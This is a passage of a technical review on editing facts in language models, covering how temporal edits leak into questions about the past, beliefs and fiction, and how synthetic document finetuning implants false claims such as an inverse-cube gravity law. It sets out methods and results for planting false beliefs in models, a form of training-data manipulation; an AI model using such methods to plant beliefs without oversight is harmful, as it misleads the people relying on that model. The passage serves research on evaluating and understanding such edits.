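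AToKe has three kinds of edit. A single edit moves the model one step along a chain of successive facts, for example from Obama to Trump as president. Repeated edits continue to the end of the chain. An extending edit keeps the same answer but moves its end date later, so Biden's term runs to 2023 instead of 2022. After a single or repeated edit, the test covers both the current fact and the one before it. Some questions give explicit dates, such as who was president from 2009 to 2017, and others use relative ones, such as who was president in the previous term.

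Yin and colleagues edited one record at a time and put the new fact's dates into the edit prompt, but this did not preserve the model's answers about the past. After a single edit with ROME, GPT-J correctly answered 99.99% of dated questions about the current fact, but only 2.41% of dated questions about the earlier fact and 1.56% of questions about the previous holder. With MEMIT, the figures were 99.66%, 2.22% and 1.21%.

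Repeated edits did even more damage. After a whole chain of edits, the models correctly answered fewer than 0.3% of dated questions about the chain's earlier facts. The editing method had just written many of those facts, with dates, and the model had given them correctly until the next edit. Extending edits scored above 99.9% with both methods, but they are a weak test for leaks because the answer never changes.

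An edit that changes the president from Obama to Trump also changes the right answer to "Who was the previous president?" from George W. Bush to Obama. A model that kept all its old answers would get this wrong, so a low score on these "previous holder" questions is not by itself a sign of leaks. Questions that give a date are a cleaner test because their answers should stay the same. But even for these, Yin and colleagues report only accuracy, so their scores don't separate wrong answers that name the new president from those that name somebody else.

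The scores also depend on how well GPT-J knew the old facts before editing. In *Multi-granularity Temporal Knowledge Editing over Large Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter check, keeping a record only if the model answered every rewording of the question about the old fact correctly and every rewording about the new fact incorrectly. Only 144 of AToKe's single-edit records passed. They also found that 83% of the benchmark is about one relation, which team a player plays for.

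On those 144 records, historical accuracy was 29.86%, compared with 20.25% on the full set, and accuracy on current facts was 90.97%, compared with 99.95%. (Zhao and colleagues attribute these results to their own method, but their full-set figures are identical to those Yin and colleagues published for ROME with the remedy described next, so the figures for the 144 records probably come from that combination too.) Gaps in what the model knew before editing therefore explain part of AToKe's low historical scores. But the model had known all 144 old facts reliably, and after editing it still got about 70% of them wrong.

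### Writing the old fact back in

Yin and colleagues' remedy is METO (Multi-Editing with Time Objective), which works on top of any editing method. It first prompts the model for its current version of the fact. It then edits in both the old and new versions with their dates, rather than only the new one. Finally, it edits the model to predict the dates from the fact, so that "Donald Trump is the President of the United States from" continues with "2017 to 2021". For Pluto, an engineer would edit in "planet" with dates ending in 2006 and "dwarf planet" with dates starting then.

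| Questions (% correct on AToKe) | ROME | ROME with METO | MEMIT | MEMIT with METO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current fact, with dates | 99.99 | 99.95 | 99.66 | 86.40 |
| Current fact, asked as "current" | 81.64 | 78.88 | 75.31 | 74.07 |
| Earlier fact, with dates | 2.41 | 20.25 | 2.22 | 30.31 |
| Previous holder | 1.56 | 16.29 | 1.21 | 24.32 |
| All earlier facts in a chain, after the last edit | 0.26 | 15.92 | 0.27 | 21.93 |

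The gains are large, but the edited models still get at least two-thirds of historical questions wrong. With MEMIT, METO also lowers the score on the current fact by 13 points. Yin and colleagues suggest that MEMIT gains more than ROME on historical questions because it can write several facts at once.

METO restores only the fact that the model held just before the edit. It leaves out older facts, such as who was president before Obama, on the assumption that the model already treats them as past. AToKe can't test that assumption, because its chains begin with the fact the model currently holds.

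### How a model takes a date into account

Unedited models can often give different answers for different years, so they must combine the date with the subject somewhere. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of the model that do this. They removed connections one by one and kept those that mattered for the right answer to a prompt such as "In 1999, the president of South Korea was". They did the same for facts that don't change, such as the colour of a fruit's flesh. Each layer's attention consists of several *heads*. In Llama 2 7B, two heads, in layers 15 and 18, appeared in almost every resulting network for dated facts and in none of those for unchanging ones.

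Switching off these *temporal heads* lowered the average probability of the right answer to dated prompts from 29.7% to 25.6%, and the model often named a president from another year. For facts that don't change over time, the probability barely moved, from 61.8% to 61.7%. In the smaller Phi-3-mini, switching off one head lowered the score on dated facts from 35.4% to 26.0%. The heads also responded, though more weakly, to dates described in words, such as "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens". In one case the researchers copied a head's output from a prompt with the right date into a prompt that the model was getting wrong, and the model's answer changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, the correct president for that year. The models kept most of their accuracy on dated facts without these heads, so they must also rely heavily on other parts to recall those facts.

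In *PRISM Edit*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used the noise-and-restore experiment that Meng, Bau and colleagues had used to locate facts for ROME. They ran it on Llama 3 8B with 500 dated facts that the model recalled correctly. They changed the experiment by adding noise to the subject's words and the date's words in separate runs. They also restored the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks separately.

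When the noise was on the subject, the early feed-forward blocks at the last token of the subject's name mattered most. Restoring the layer 4 block recovered 54.9 percentage points of the right answer's probability. Restoring those blocks did almost nothing when the noise was on the date. Attention carried the date directly to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The effect there was 35.6 points at layer 10, several layers before the subject's information arrived at around layer 16.

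They also compared the model's internal states for the same subject under an old date and a new one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. At the last token of the subject's name, the similarity was at least 0.97 throughout layers 4 to 8, the layers that editing methods change in this model. At the last token of the prompt, it rose to about 0.82 in the middle layers, as the same subject information reached both prompts, then fell to about 0.70 as the different dates took effect. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model first looks up the subject in much the same way whatever the date, and that later layers use the date to choose among possible answers.

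To check this, they blocked an edited model's attention from the prompt's last token to the date. Blocking it in layers 2 to 8 cut the share of records where the model got both the old and the new answer right from 74% to 23%, while accuracy on undated prompts stayed at 76%. Blocking it in layers 9 to 15, where the tracing had found the most date information moving, had no effect, and blocking it in layers 16 to 31 lowered the share by one point. The date apparently has to reach the last token in the early layers, even though it affects the answer in later ones.

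Huang and colleagues cite the temporal heads as support for their account, but the two findings don't fully agree. Park and colleagues tentatively identified temporal heads in layers 18 and 23 of Llama 3 8B, and blocking attention to the date in those layers made almost no difference. Those heads may pick up date information that earlier layers have already moved to other tokens, or other heads may take over when attention to the date is blocked.

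### Can one write separate two dates?

ROME and its successors write an edit at the last token of the subject's name, where the model's state hardly depends on the date. Huang and colleagues express the difficulty as an inequality:

`‖ΔW·k_new − ΔW·k_old‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ · ‖k_new − k_old‖`

ΔW is the change an edit makes to the weight matrix, and `k_new` and `k_old` are the matrix's inputs (the keys) for the prompts with the new and old dates. The left side measures how differently the edit affects the two prompts. If the keys are nearly the same, the right side is close to zero unless ΔW is very large, so both prompts get nearly the same edit. The keys in Llama 3 are about as similar as those in the invented Pluto example, where the historical prompt received 98% of the change.

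Huang and colleagues' measurements don't fully support their claim that this is a geometric limit no optimizer or training objective can overcome. Two keys of length 1 with a cosine of 0.97 are about 0.24 apart, so an edit can still give them different outputs if ΔW is at least four times as large as the difference it has to produce. A change that large is possible, though it would probably damage other facts. Their similarity figure is also for the model's internal states in general, not for the exact inputs to the edited matrix.

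Their own results include a counterexample. When they used AlphaEdit to give GPT-J the old and new facts as two separate edits, the edited model gave both answers correctly for 95.3% of real updates and 99.8% of records in another dataset. They suggest that GPT-J's weaker handling of dates may interact with the way AlphaEdit protects existing knowledge. The two keys may have differed enough for AlphaEdit to separate them, or it may have written a blend of the two values that later layers could read correctly for either date.

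### PRISM Edit

PRISM Edit leaves the choice between dates to the later layers. For each fact it searches for one value that makes the model give the right answer under every date, then writes that value at the subject. The search minimizes

`L_new + 2·L_old + 2·L_undated + penalties`

Each L measures how badly the model predicts the answer it should give. For Pluto, `L_new` would measure this for "dwarf planet" after a prompt dated 2010, `L_old` for "planet" after a prompt dated 1990, and `L_undated` for "dwarf planet" after a prompt with no date. The penalties limit side effects and the size of the change. PRISM Edit then writes the value into several layers, using the same kind of protected directions as AlphaEdit.

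The researchers first tested the value without changing any weights, by inserting it into layer 8 of Llama 3 at the subject's position and running the rest of the model as usual. For 98 of 100 records, the model then gave the right answer for the new date, for the old date and with no date. With a value optimized only for the new answer, the model got all three right for just one record. It answered every new-date prompt correctly but only 2% of old-date prompts, much like ROME on AToKe. In these tests, one value could support both answers, but only when the researchers had optimized it for the old answer too.

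In a test on 100 real updates, the edited model gave the new answer to at least 69% of undated prompts with `L_undated`, but only 36 to 45% without it. Without `L_undated`, raising the weight on the old answer from 1 to 2 increased historical accuracy from 67% to 77%. Raising it to 3 added one more percentage point but lowered accuracy on the new answer from 73% to 64%.

Huang and colleagues built two datasets for the main tests. TimeConflict has 22,708 records for 24 relations from Wikidata. Each record has an old object and a new one that replaced it after the start of 2023. The dates are given to the day, but the main experiments use only the year. In one record, Olivia Chow succeeds John Tory as mayor of Toronto. A fictional version of the dataset replaces each new object with a random one of the same kind. The other dataset adds dates to 6,219 CounterFact records. In one of these, William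 Hardy Wilson is an architect "prior to 2027" and a journalist "from 2027 onward".

They edited 1,000 records from each dataset, in batches of 100, and counted an answer as correct if the generated text contained the right name. On augmented CounterFact, Llama 3 gave both the old and the new answer correctly for 82.4% of records after PRISM Edit, against 46.8% after AlphaEdit and 35.0% with METO. On the real updates in TimeConflict the figures were only 37.4%, 19.4% and 13.1%, and on the fictional ones 22.8%, 6.5% and 4.6%. The results vary enormously between models, especially for AlphaEdit:

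| Both answers correct (%) | Augmented CounterFact: AlphaEdit | Augmented CounterFact: PRISM Edit | Real updates: AlphaEdit | Real updates: PRISM Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 46.8 | 82.4 | 19.4 | 37.4 |
| GPT-J 6B | 99.8 | 99.0 | 95.3 | 97.7 |
| GPT-2 XL 1.5B | 1.5 | 84.1 | 6.7 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.6 | 84.1 | 19.2 | 41.2 |

An engineer therefore can't assume that a method that keeps dates apart in one model will do so in another. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since GPT-J falls between Llama 3 and Qwen3. After editing with AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer for 99.4% of augmented CounterFact records and the old answer for 1.5%, even though the researchers had used AlphaEdit to write both.

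PRISM Edit's lead is even larger on undated prompts. On augmented CounterFact, Llama 3 gave the new answer to 82.5% of them with PRISM Edit and 33.6% with AlphaEdit. But PRISM Edit had trained on an undated prompt, while the AlphaEdit edits all had dates. The comparison mainly shows that an edit with a date in its prompt may not change the answer to the undated question, so an engineer who adds dates to protect answers about the past should also include an undated prompt.

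### Do the old and new answers compete?

The joint score can show whether the two answers interfere with each other. With AlphaEdit on augmented CounterFact, Llama 3 gave the new answer correctly for 64.5% of records and the old one for 80.6%. It gave both correctly for 46.8% of records, compared with the 52.0% (0.645 × 0.806) expected if the two were independent.

That gap could not have been much larger, because given those two separate scores the joint score had to be at least 45.1%. Only 1.7% of records had both answers wrong, so when the model missed one answer, it almost always had the other right, as one would expect if the two were competing for the same place in the weights. MEMIT shows a bigger gap, with 20.2% jointly correct against an expected 28.8%. PRISM Edit has practically none, at 82.4% against 82.5%.

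Competition matters less on the real updates. AlphaEdit's joint score was 19.4%, against an expected 21.6%, and PRISM Edit's was 37.4%, against an expected 36.0%. Both answers were wrong for about 26% of records with AlphaEdit and 17% with PRISM Edit, which means that many edits failed to install either answer.

PRISM Edit's failures mostly happen when it writes the value into the weights. In a sample of 100 augmented CounterFact records, 26 failed, and for 25 of those the value still worked when the researchers inserted it directly. The edited model gave the new answer correctly on only 26.9% of the failed records, compared with 69.2% for the old answer, so most of these failures were not leaks.

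### Why the two sets of scores can't be compared

MEMIT's historical accuracy was 2.22% on AToKe, where Yin and colleagues gave it only the new fact, and 60.9% on augmented CounterFact, where Huang and colleagues also gave it the old fact as a second edit. The higher score includes old answers that MEMIT had just written into the model, so it doesn't show that MEMIT became better at preserving what the model knew about the past.

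The models also differed in how many of the tested facts they could recall before editing. Yin and colleagues selected facts that GPT-J could recall. Huang and colleagues didn't do this for their main tests, and the unedited Llama 3 gave the old answer for only 48.7% of augmented CounterFact records and 15.7% of TimeConflict records. After PRISM Edit, it did so for 95.5% and 60.8%. These results show that an edit can install a pair of dated answers, including many that the model didn't give before. To show how much of the model's existing historical knowledge survived, the researchers would need to report separately on records where it gave the correct old answer before the edit.

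The number of edits also matters. Yin and colleagues tested each edit on its own, but Huang and colleagues tested after putting 1,000 records into the same model. ROME scored 99.99% on the current fact in AToKe but 0.0% on every current-fact question in Huang and colleagues' Llama 3 tests. Its historical accuracy in those tests was 0.1% or less. Since the model no longer gave the new answer either, this probably reflects damage from so many edits rather than a severe leak. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues had seen such damage after far fewer edits.

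### Edits that apply only when the date matches

Zhao and colleagues' own method, SPIKE (Sparse Parameter-Injected Knowledge Editing), stores edits in a table and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. Each entry holds a subject, a relation, a period and a set of small vectors optimized at the tokens for the start date, the end date and the subject. SPIKE extracts the subject and date from each question and looks for a matching entry. If the exact date has no match, it tries the month and then the year, requiring a closer match on the relation at each step. If it finds an entry, it adds the stored vectors to the model's internal states in a late layer, and if it doesn't, the original model answers.

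They tested SPIKE on GPT-J with their own benchmark, MTKE, which covers 44 relations and has dates to the year, month or day. The strict check of prior knowledge reduced it to 467 records where the old and new facts have equally precise dates, and 362 where the precision differs. On the 467 records, SPIKE answered 85.0% of historical questions and 84.4% of current ones correctly. With METO, the best historical score was 26.6% (MEMIT) and the best current score was 91.2% (ROME). On the 362 mixed-precision records, SPIKE scored 80.7% on historical questions and 75.7% on current ones. Without the vectors at the date tokens, SPIKE's current score on the 467 records fell to 50.1%, while its historical score fell only to 82.7%.

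The model knew all of these old facts before it was edited, so this is the clearest evidence that an edited model can retain historical knowledge. It also means that a perfect date check would score close to 100%. Many of the remaining errors are presumably historical questions that SPIKE matched to an edit by mistake. Such mistakes seem most likely around a handover. For example, a table with only years can't distinguish a question about 10 January 2025, when Biden was still president, from one about the end of that month.

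Sending a question to the original model also doesn't always give the right answer. If an old model names Obama as the president and an edit changes this to Trump, the original model will still answer "Who was the previous president?" with Bush, when the answer should now be Obama.

Huang and colleagues tested two other methods that keep edits outside the original weights, GRACE and WISE. On real updates in Llama 3, when questions used the same wording as the edits, GRACE got both the old and new answers right for 93.5% of records, compared with 37.4% for PRISM Edit. On reworded questions, GRACE's accuracy was 7.5% for new answers and 13.9% for old ones, the same as the unedited model's, while PRISM Edit scored 48.1% and 51.1%. GRACE also performed the same as the unedited model on undated questions. It kept the old and new facts apart by affecting little beyond the exact prompts used in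 the edits.

WISE barely changed the model. Its scores for new and old answers were 9.0% and 15.5%, compared with 9.5% and 15.7% before editing. A method that teaches the model nothing will appear to preserve its answers about the past perfectly, so a historical score means little without the score on the new fact.

### Updates from 2024 and 2025

That warning also applies to a test that used recent news. In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) collected changes between January 2024 and October 2025 in ten areas, including company leadership, sports transfers and economic policy. They updated Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data ends in December 2023, and asked it about the new facts and earlier ones, such as who was the richest person in the world in March 2014.

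| Llama 3.1 8B (% correct) | Before 2024 | New facts at a single date |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 45.95 | 11.31 |
| ROME | 10.81 | 2.92 |
| MEMIT | 25.23 | 7.99 |
| WISE | 46.85 | 11.11 |
| Finetuning (LoRA) | 35.14 | 71.15 |
| Plain retrieval | 10.81 | 80.31 |

ROME and MEMIT made the model much worse at answering historical questions without teaching it the new facts. New answers displacing old ones therefore can't be the main cause, and general damage from many edits is a likelier explanation. WISE preserved the model's historical answers but taught it none of the new facts. Its apparent gain over the unedited model on historical questions is a single question if, as the percentages imply, there were only 111. Finetuning with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model, taught it most of the new facts and lowered its historical score by about 11 points. That is a better tradeoff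 than either locate-and-edit method, ROME or MEMIT, achieved here.

Plain retrieval, which finds relevant records and puts them in the prompt, reduced historical accuracy as much as ROME did, from 61.26% to 9.91% with GPT-4o. The model's weights hadn't changed, but the retrieved records were all from 2024 and 2025, and they evidently kept it from giving correct answers it could give without them. The researchers' system, Chronos, prompts the model to recall earlier events and places them on a timeline with the retrieved ones. GPT-4o scored 63.96% on historical questions with Chronos, but 6.31% when the researchers removed the recall step. An engineer who replaces an edit with a database of current facts can therefore still get those facts in answers about the past, unless the database or the prompt also covers the past.

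*Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing* (2024) describes such a database, which stores each edit in a graph with the dates when it starts and stops being true.

### How the scoring affects the result

Some temporal methods look much better when researchers compare the probabilities of two answers than when they read what the model writes. *Engram Injection* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) trained add-on weights for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to store dated facts about invented people, such as a preference that changes from Boston to Seattle. The model received the current time as a set of numbers fed into its layers, not as a date in the question.

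With 100 such changes, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 94.8% of cases after the change, and gave the old answer a higher probability in 99% of cases before it. Those tests used times that had appeared in training. The researchers then trained new versions and tested them on a length of time since the update that they had kept out of training. Each test was a pair of questions, one about before the update and one about after it, and the model had to write the correct answer to both. It succeeded on none of the 62 pairs. The original model got 59 pairs right with the full dated history in its prompt, and all 62 with four retrieved records.

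The two tests differ in both timing and scoring, so the drop isn't due to scoring alone. But scoring clearly had an effect, since a simple search for the expected name would have passed 11 of the 62 pairs. Reviewing whole answers can rule out replies that contain the right name but also give a conflicting one or deny knowing the answer. Huang and colleagues scored PRISM Edit by looking for the right name in the output, so an answer naming both the old and the new mayor of Toronto could count as correct for either date.

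Testing a model only on the answers it writes can also miss facts it retains. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that, after finetuning on an update, a model can write the new answer but accept both the old and new answers as correct when asked to verify them. This suggests that the model retains the old fact in some form, which is useful for historical questions, but it may no longer distinguish which fact is current.

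Training on the change itself might help with that. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) introduces CODE, which teaches a model how the old fact gave way to the new one. On MQuAKE-T, a set of real updates, CODE reached up to 85.3% accuracy on questions that combine an updated fact with others. These questions test whether the model can reason with the update, so a good score doesn't show that it still has the old answer. Many of the updates were also no longer new, and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 60.8% of the two-step questions correctly before any editing.

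## Questions about what someone believed or what a story says

No published test appears to cover how an edited model answers questions about what another person believes or what a novel says. The available evidence is all indirect and much weaker than the evidence about dates. It comes from how editing methods work, tests of unedited models, and experiments in which models are trained on false claims and then checked for other changes.

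### Where the believer's name falls in the sentence

Naming the believer after the subject causes the same problem as putting a date after it. "Is Pluto a planet?" and "Is Pluto a planet according to Tombaugh?" are identical up to "Pluto", where ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit write the new fact, so the edit contributes the same thing to both. Only later layers, which also receive the words "according to Tombaugh", can process the two questions differently.

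When a question names the believer first, as in "Did Tombaugh believe that Pluto was a planet?", the model's state at "Pluto" can already carry information about Tombaugh. Slocum and colleagues encountered this effect when they used AlphaEdit to implant complicated claims. They point out that the representation at the end of the subject's name also contains information about everything earlier in the sentence. When they put a lot of wording around the subject, the edit became tied to that wording instead of to the subject. They got their best results with short subjects and little context.

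But ROME works against this, because it averages the key over random preceding text, and "Tombaugh believed that" is another short piece of such text. Researchers would need to measure how far the phrase moves the key. If the phrase moves the key as little as a date did in Huang and colleagues' tracing, the framed question will receive nearly the whole edit.

The later layers may still find the right answer. The edit changes what the model retrieves at "Pluto", but the model also retrieves information at "Tombaugh", which a locate-and-edit method mostly leaves unchanged. This should help most with people who are famous for the belief. Much of what people write about Ptolemy concerns his view that the Earth is at the centre of the universe, so a model could probably report that view even after an edit to its own knowledge of astronomy. A model has much less to draw on for an obscure astronomer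 or a minor character in a novel.

The model may also have another chance to take the context into account if it can answer in a full sentence rather than one word. When it writes "Tombaugh believed that Pluto was a", it repeats "Pluto", this time after Tombaugh's name, so the key at that second mention can reflect the context.

All of this is an inference from how the methods work. To test it, a researcher could take a set of edits and write each framed question in two versions, one with the believer or the story before the subject and one with it after:

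- "According to Tombaugh, Pluto was a"
- "Pluto, according to Tombaugh, was a"

A third version would put unrelated words of about the same length before a plain question, to show how much any preceding text changes the key. The researcher would record the key at "Pluto" in each version, calculate how much of the edit reaches it, and count leaks. If the argument is right, locate-and-edit methods should leak more when the believer comes second, and leaks in the other version should be less common the further the key is from the edited one. The unedited model needs to answer both versions too, because one word order may be harder. Blocking attention from the end of the prompt to the believer's name, as Huang and colleagues did with dates, would show whether the later layers were responsible for the correct answers.

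We can infer little from this argument about synthetic document finetuning (SDF), because SDF doesn't write at one chosen word. SDF can change how later layers combine a claim with its context, which may help or hurt.

### How well unedited models report beliefs

A model that confuses belief with fact before an edit will presumably do so afterwards, so a test of leaks needs a baseline. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) provides one with a benchmark called KaBLE. The benchmark puts each of 1,000 sentences, some true and some false, into 13 kinds of question, making 13,000 questions. Some ask whether the sentence is true. Others state that somebody believes it and then ask whether that person does, as in "I believe that Pluto is as massive as the Earth. Do I believe that Pluto is as massive as the Earth?"

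The answer to that question is yes, whatever Pluto's mass is. But when the belief was false, the 15 models in the study were right only 54.4% of the time if the speaker was describing their own belief, compared with 80.7% if the question was about somebody else's.

The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 and covers 24 models. On first-person beliefs, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% when the belief was true to 64.4% when it was false. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The newer models in the study again did better on third-person questions, averaging 95% on other people's false beliefs and 62.6% on the speaker's own.

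Models seem to make these errors by answering whether a claim is true when the question is what someone believes. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) describes this as fact-checking that overrides the user's stated belief. This is close to the reverse of sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user who is wrong. The original benchmark used only the verb "believe", so the newer study tests 18 verbs and compares instructions that require, permit or forbid fact-checking. Belief questions for an edited model should likewise vary the verb and make clear that they are about the person's view.

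For edits, the third-person results are the more encouraging ones, because most belief questions that an engineer would worry about are about somebody else. But KaBLE states the belief in the prompt, so the model only has to repeat it. A question about what Tombaugh believed usually doesn't state his view, so the model has to recall it from the same weights that the edit has changed. An edited model could therefore do perfectly on KaBLE and still let the edit affect its answer to every question that leaves the belief unstated.

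KaBLE also reveals a problem with comparing a model's scores before and after a correction. Suppose a model wrongly gives Pluto the mass of the Earth, as astronomers did in 1931, and an engineer corrects it. The edited model now treats the astronomers' belief as false, and models are worse at reporting beliefs that they treat as false. If GPT-4o's first-person scores applied here, accuracy would drop by about 34 points even if the edit didn't change the model's stored information about who believed what. The drop should be much smaller with third-person questions, but it could still be mistaken for the edit leaking into belief contexts.

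Testers can deal with this in two ways. They can include a control group of beliefs that the model already treated as false before the edit, and see how often it misreports those. They can also look at the wrong answers. If the edited model answers that astronomers in 1931 put Pluto's mass at 0.2% of the Earth's, it has attributed the new answer to them, which is a leak. If it answers that they can't have believed Pluto was as massive as the Earth because it isn't, it has made the kind of mistake that unedited models make on KaBLE.

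### What characters in a story know

Newer models still have trouble separating what a reader knows from what a character knows. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, wrote 500 questions based on short stories that people posted online. In one, a man throws a stick for his dog in a park. The narrator mentions that the dog has stopped beside an injured person deep in the bushes, where the man can't see them. The model has to predict whether the man will look for his dog or call an ambulance.

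People with no practice chose correctly 92% of the time. The best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, scored 23 points lower, GPT-5.4 scored 61%, and GPT-4o did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. A second task was to say whether a character in a story acted on something they couldn't know. People scored 76% and Claude 4.5 Opus 68%, while the other models scored about 60% or less. Developers have released stronger models since, so these scores may be out of date.

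The model's mistake is to attribute knowledge of a fact in the story to someone who has no access to it. Yang and colleagues give two reasons why their test is harder than earlier ones, and both matter for testing edits. Earlier tests often ask directly what a character thinks, so the model can tell that it needs to consider what the character knows. GPT-5.4 scored 90% on one such set of 40-word stories about where things are. Many earlier tests also describe a change, such as somebody moving the milk from a basket to a box while another person is out of the room. The text then contains both possible answers, and the model only has to pick the right one for each person.

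A question about a past belief may not mention belief, the old answer or the new one. For example, a user might ask how many planets Tombaugh would have listed for a class of students, without mentioning nine or eight. An edited model might do badly on this question but well on "Did Tombaugh believe that Pluto was a planet?", so a test should include both kinds.

### Training on claims that are marked as false

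Slocum and colleagues found that when a model is trained on a document that says at the top that its contents are false, it often learns those contents as fact, rather than learning only that such a document exists. This is the closest published evidence on whether models keep a claim tied to its context during training, because a "false" label is a kind of context, like "in this novel".

They implanted 24 false claims, which they sorted into four classes by how strongly each conflicts with what the model already knows:

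| Class | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | None, because the training data ends earlier |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV league in 2022 | Contradicts reports of one recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge |
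| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

In one experiment, researchers began every synthetic document with a sentence saying that it was written to give language models a false belief. In another, they added a summary of the claim that specified which parts were false. Both warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. A more conspicuous label, which called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better. The models understood the warnings. When the researchers asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models noticed the disclaimer and answered no, but they didn't apply this to what they learned in training.

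Telling the model to pretend had a much larger effect. The researchers trained it on conversations instead of documents. Each conversation began with a system prompt (text placed before the user's first message) containing the false account, a statement that it was false, and an instruction to act as if it were true. When they tested the model without the prompt, it no longer held the false claims in any of the four classes. The same kind of instruction at the top of documents reduced belief but didn't reliably prevent it, so both the instruction and the conversation format seem to matter.

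Slocum and colleagues think that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers. A simpler explanation is that the false account was in the prompt throughout training, so the model could answer by reading it and had little need to store anything. This can't fully explain the result, because one of the warnings also came with a summary of the false account, and the models trained with that warning still learned the claims. The researchers also didn't test whether the model would still repeat the claim when told to pretend again, which would show whether it had stored the claim for use in that context or never learned it.

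The warnings were at the top of documents that otherwise asserted the claim throughout. A sentence such as "Astronomers in 1931 thought that Pluto was about as massive as the Earth" attributes the claim where it appears, and a model may handle that much better, but an engineer using SDF for a correction can't assume it will. If the synthetic documents describe the old belief at length, some should also state the correct mass plainly, and the engineer should check that the finished model gives the new answer when asked directly for Pluto's mass.

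A smaller finding from the same research concerns fiction. One of the implanted claims was that the drug Relyvrio had shown strong results in trials and won unanimous approval. The researchers asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, using words such as "committee" and "voting" that might trigger the claim. In their example, the SDF model wrote a scene in which a character reviews the Relyvrio results. Novelists often use real facts, so this isn't strictly a leak, but the implanted claim did appear in a story without being requested. Adding the ordinary web pages and the short tag to training made such intrusions less common but didn't eliminate them.

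The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the internal states of a smaller model to separate implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. It identified most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones. Some of the features it relied on respond to hypothetical scenarios, so a model may keep some internal sign that an implanted claim differs slightly from the rest of its knowledge. However, the synthetic documents used words of surprise unusually often, and the classifier may have detected that instead.

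Answers from a single SDF model also varied with the task. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. This fits the suggestion by Hase and colleagues that different contexts can lead a model to simulate different people. Testing a model with one kind of prompt is therefore not enough to establish how it will answer another kind.

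### Telling real things from made-up ones

SDF can also blur a model's general sense of what exists, including things that have nothing to do with the implanted claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, measured this by giving a model the text "Is olivine real or fictional? It is" and reading off the probabilities it gave to "real" and "fictional" as the next word. For each thing e they calculated

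`p(e) = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))`

and averaged the result over three wordings of the question and three system prompts. They did this for 24 real things and 24 fictional ones, matched by type, so that a mineral is paired with a mineral and a river with a river. The average for the real things minus the average for the fictional ones is the model's *reality separation*. A model that always tells them apart scores 1, and a model that can't do so at all scores 0. Taking the difference also cancels out any general preference for the word "real".

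One set of pairs uses well-known fictional things, such as Hogwarts (paired with Eton College) and the Tyrell Corporation (paired with Toyota). The other set uses things the researchers made up, so the model can't have read about them. These include a mineral called orrenite (paired with olivine) and the Ondari River (paired with the Irrawaddy).

They compared two ways of implanting false claims in Qwen3 8B. For the first, ordinary SDF, they trained 25 separate models, each on 10,000 documents about one false claim. For the second, they trained a single model on documents about roughly a thousand claims, and put a tag stating the document's claim in the prompt before each document. They wanted this model to accept any claim in the tag, including claims it never saw in training, and otherwise behave normally. None of the system prompts in the real-or-fictional test contained a tag, so the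 test shows how training affected the second model's answers when no tag was present.

| Fictional things | Model | Average p for real things | Average p for fictional things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | Original | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Well known | SDF on one claim | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
| Well known | Claims tied to a tag | 0.994 | 0.009 | 0.985 |
| Made up for the test | Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
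| Made up for the test | SDF on one claim | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Made up for the test | Claims tied to a tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

SDF on a single claim lowered separation on the made-up things from 0.938 to 0.620. Nearly all of the drop came from the invented items, whose average probability of being real, according to the models, rose from less than 1% to about 34%. The models didn't start to doubt real minerals and rivers. The average doesn't show whether they accepted about a third of the invented names outright or became unsure about most of them. Tying claims to a tag lowered separation much less, to 0.842, and the change again came from the invented items.

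*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which studies how to move implanted beliefs from one saved version of a model to another, reports a similar pattern. In its three comparisons, the probability the model assigned to made-up things being real differed by 34 to 42 percentage points, while the probability for real things differed by at most 3. How a researcher implants a claim evidently strongly affects whether the model accepts unrelated made-up things.

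For questions about fiction, the result is reassuring about famous works but less so about obscure ones. After SDF, the models still gave places like Hogwarts about a 6% probability of being real, on average. They were far more likely to accept a name they had never seen, and places in a new or little-read novel would look the same to them. But the test measures whether a model thinks something exists, not whether it can report what a story says about it. A model could believe the Ondari River is real and still correctly report what happens there in a novel.

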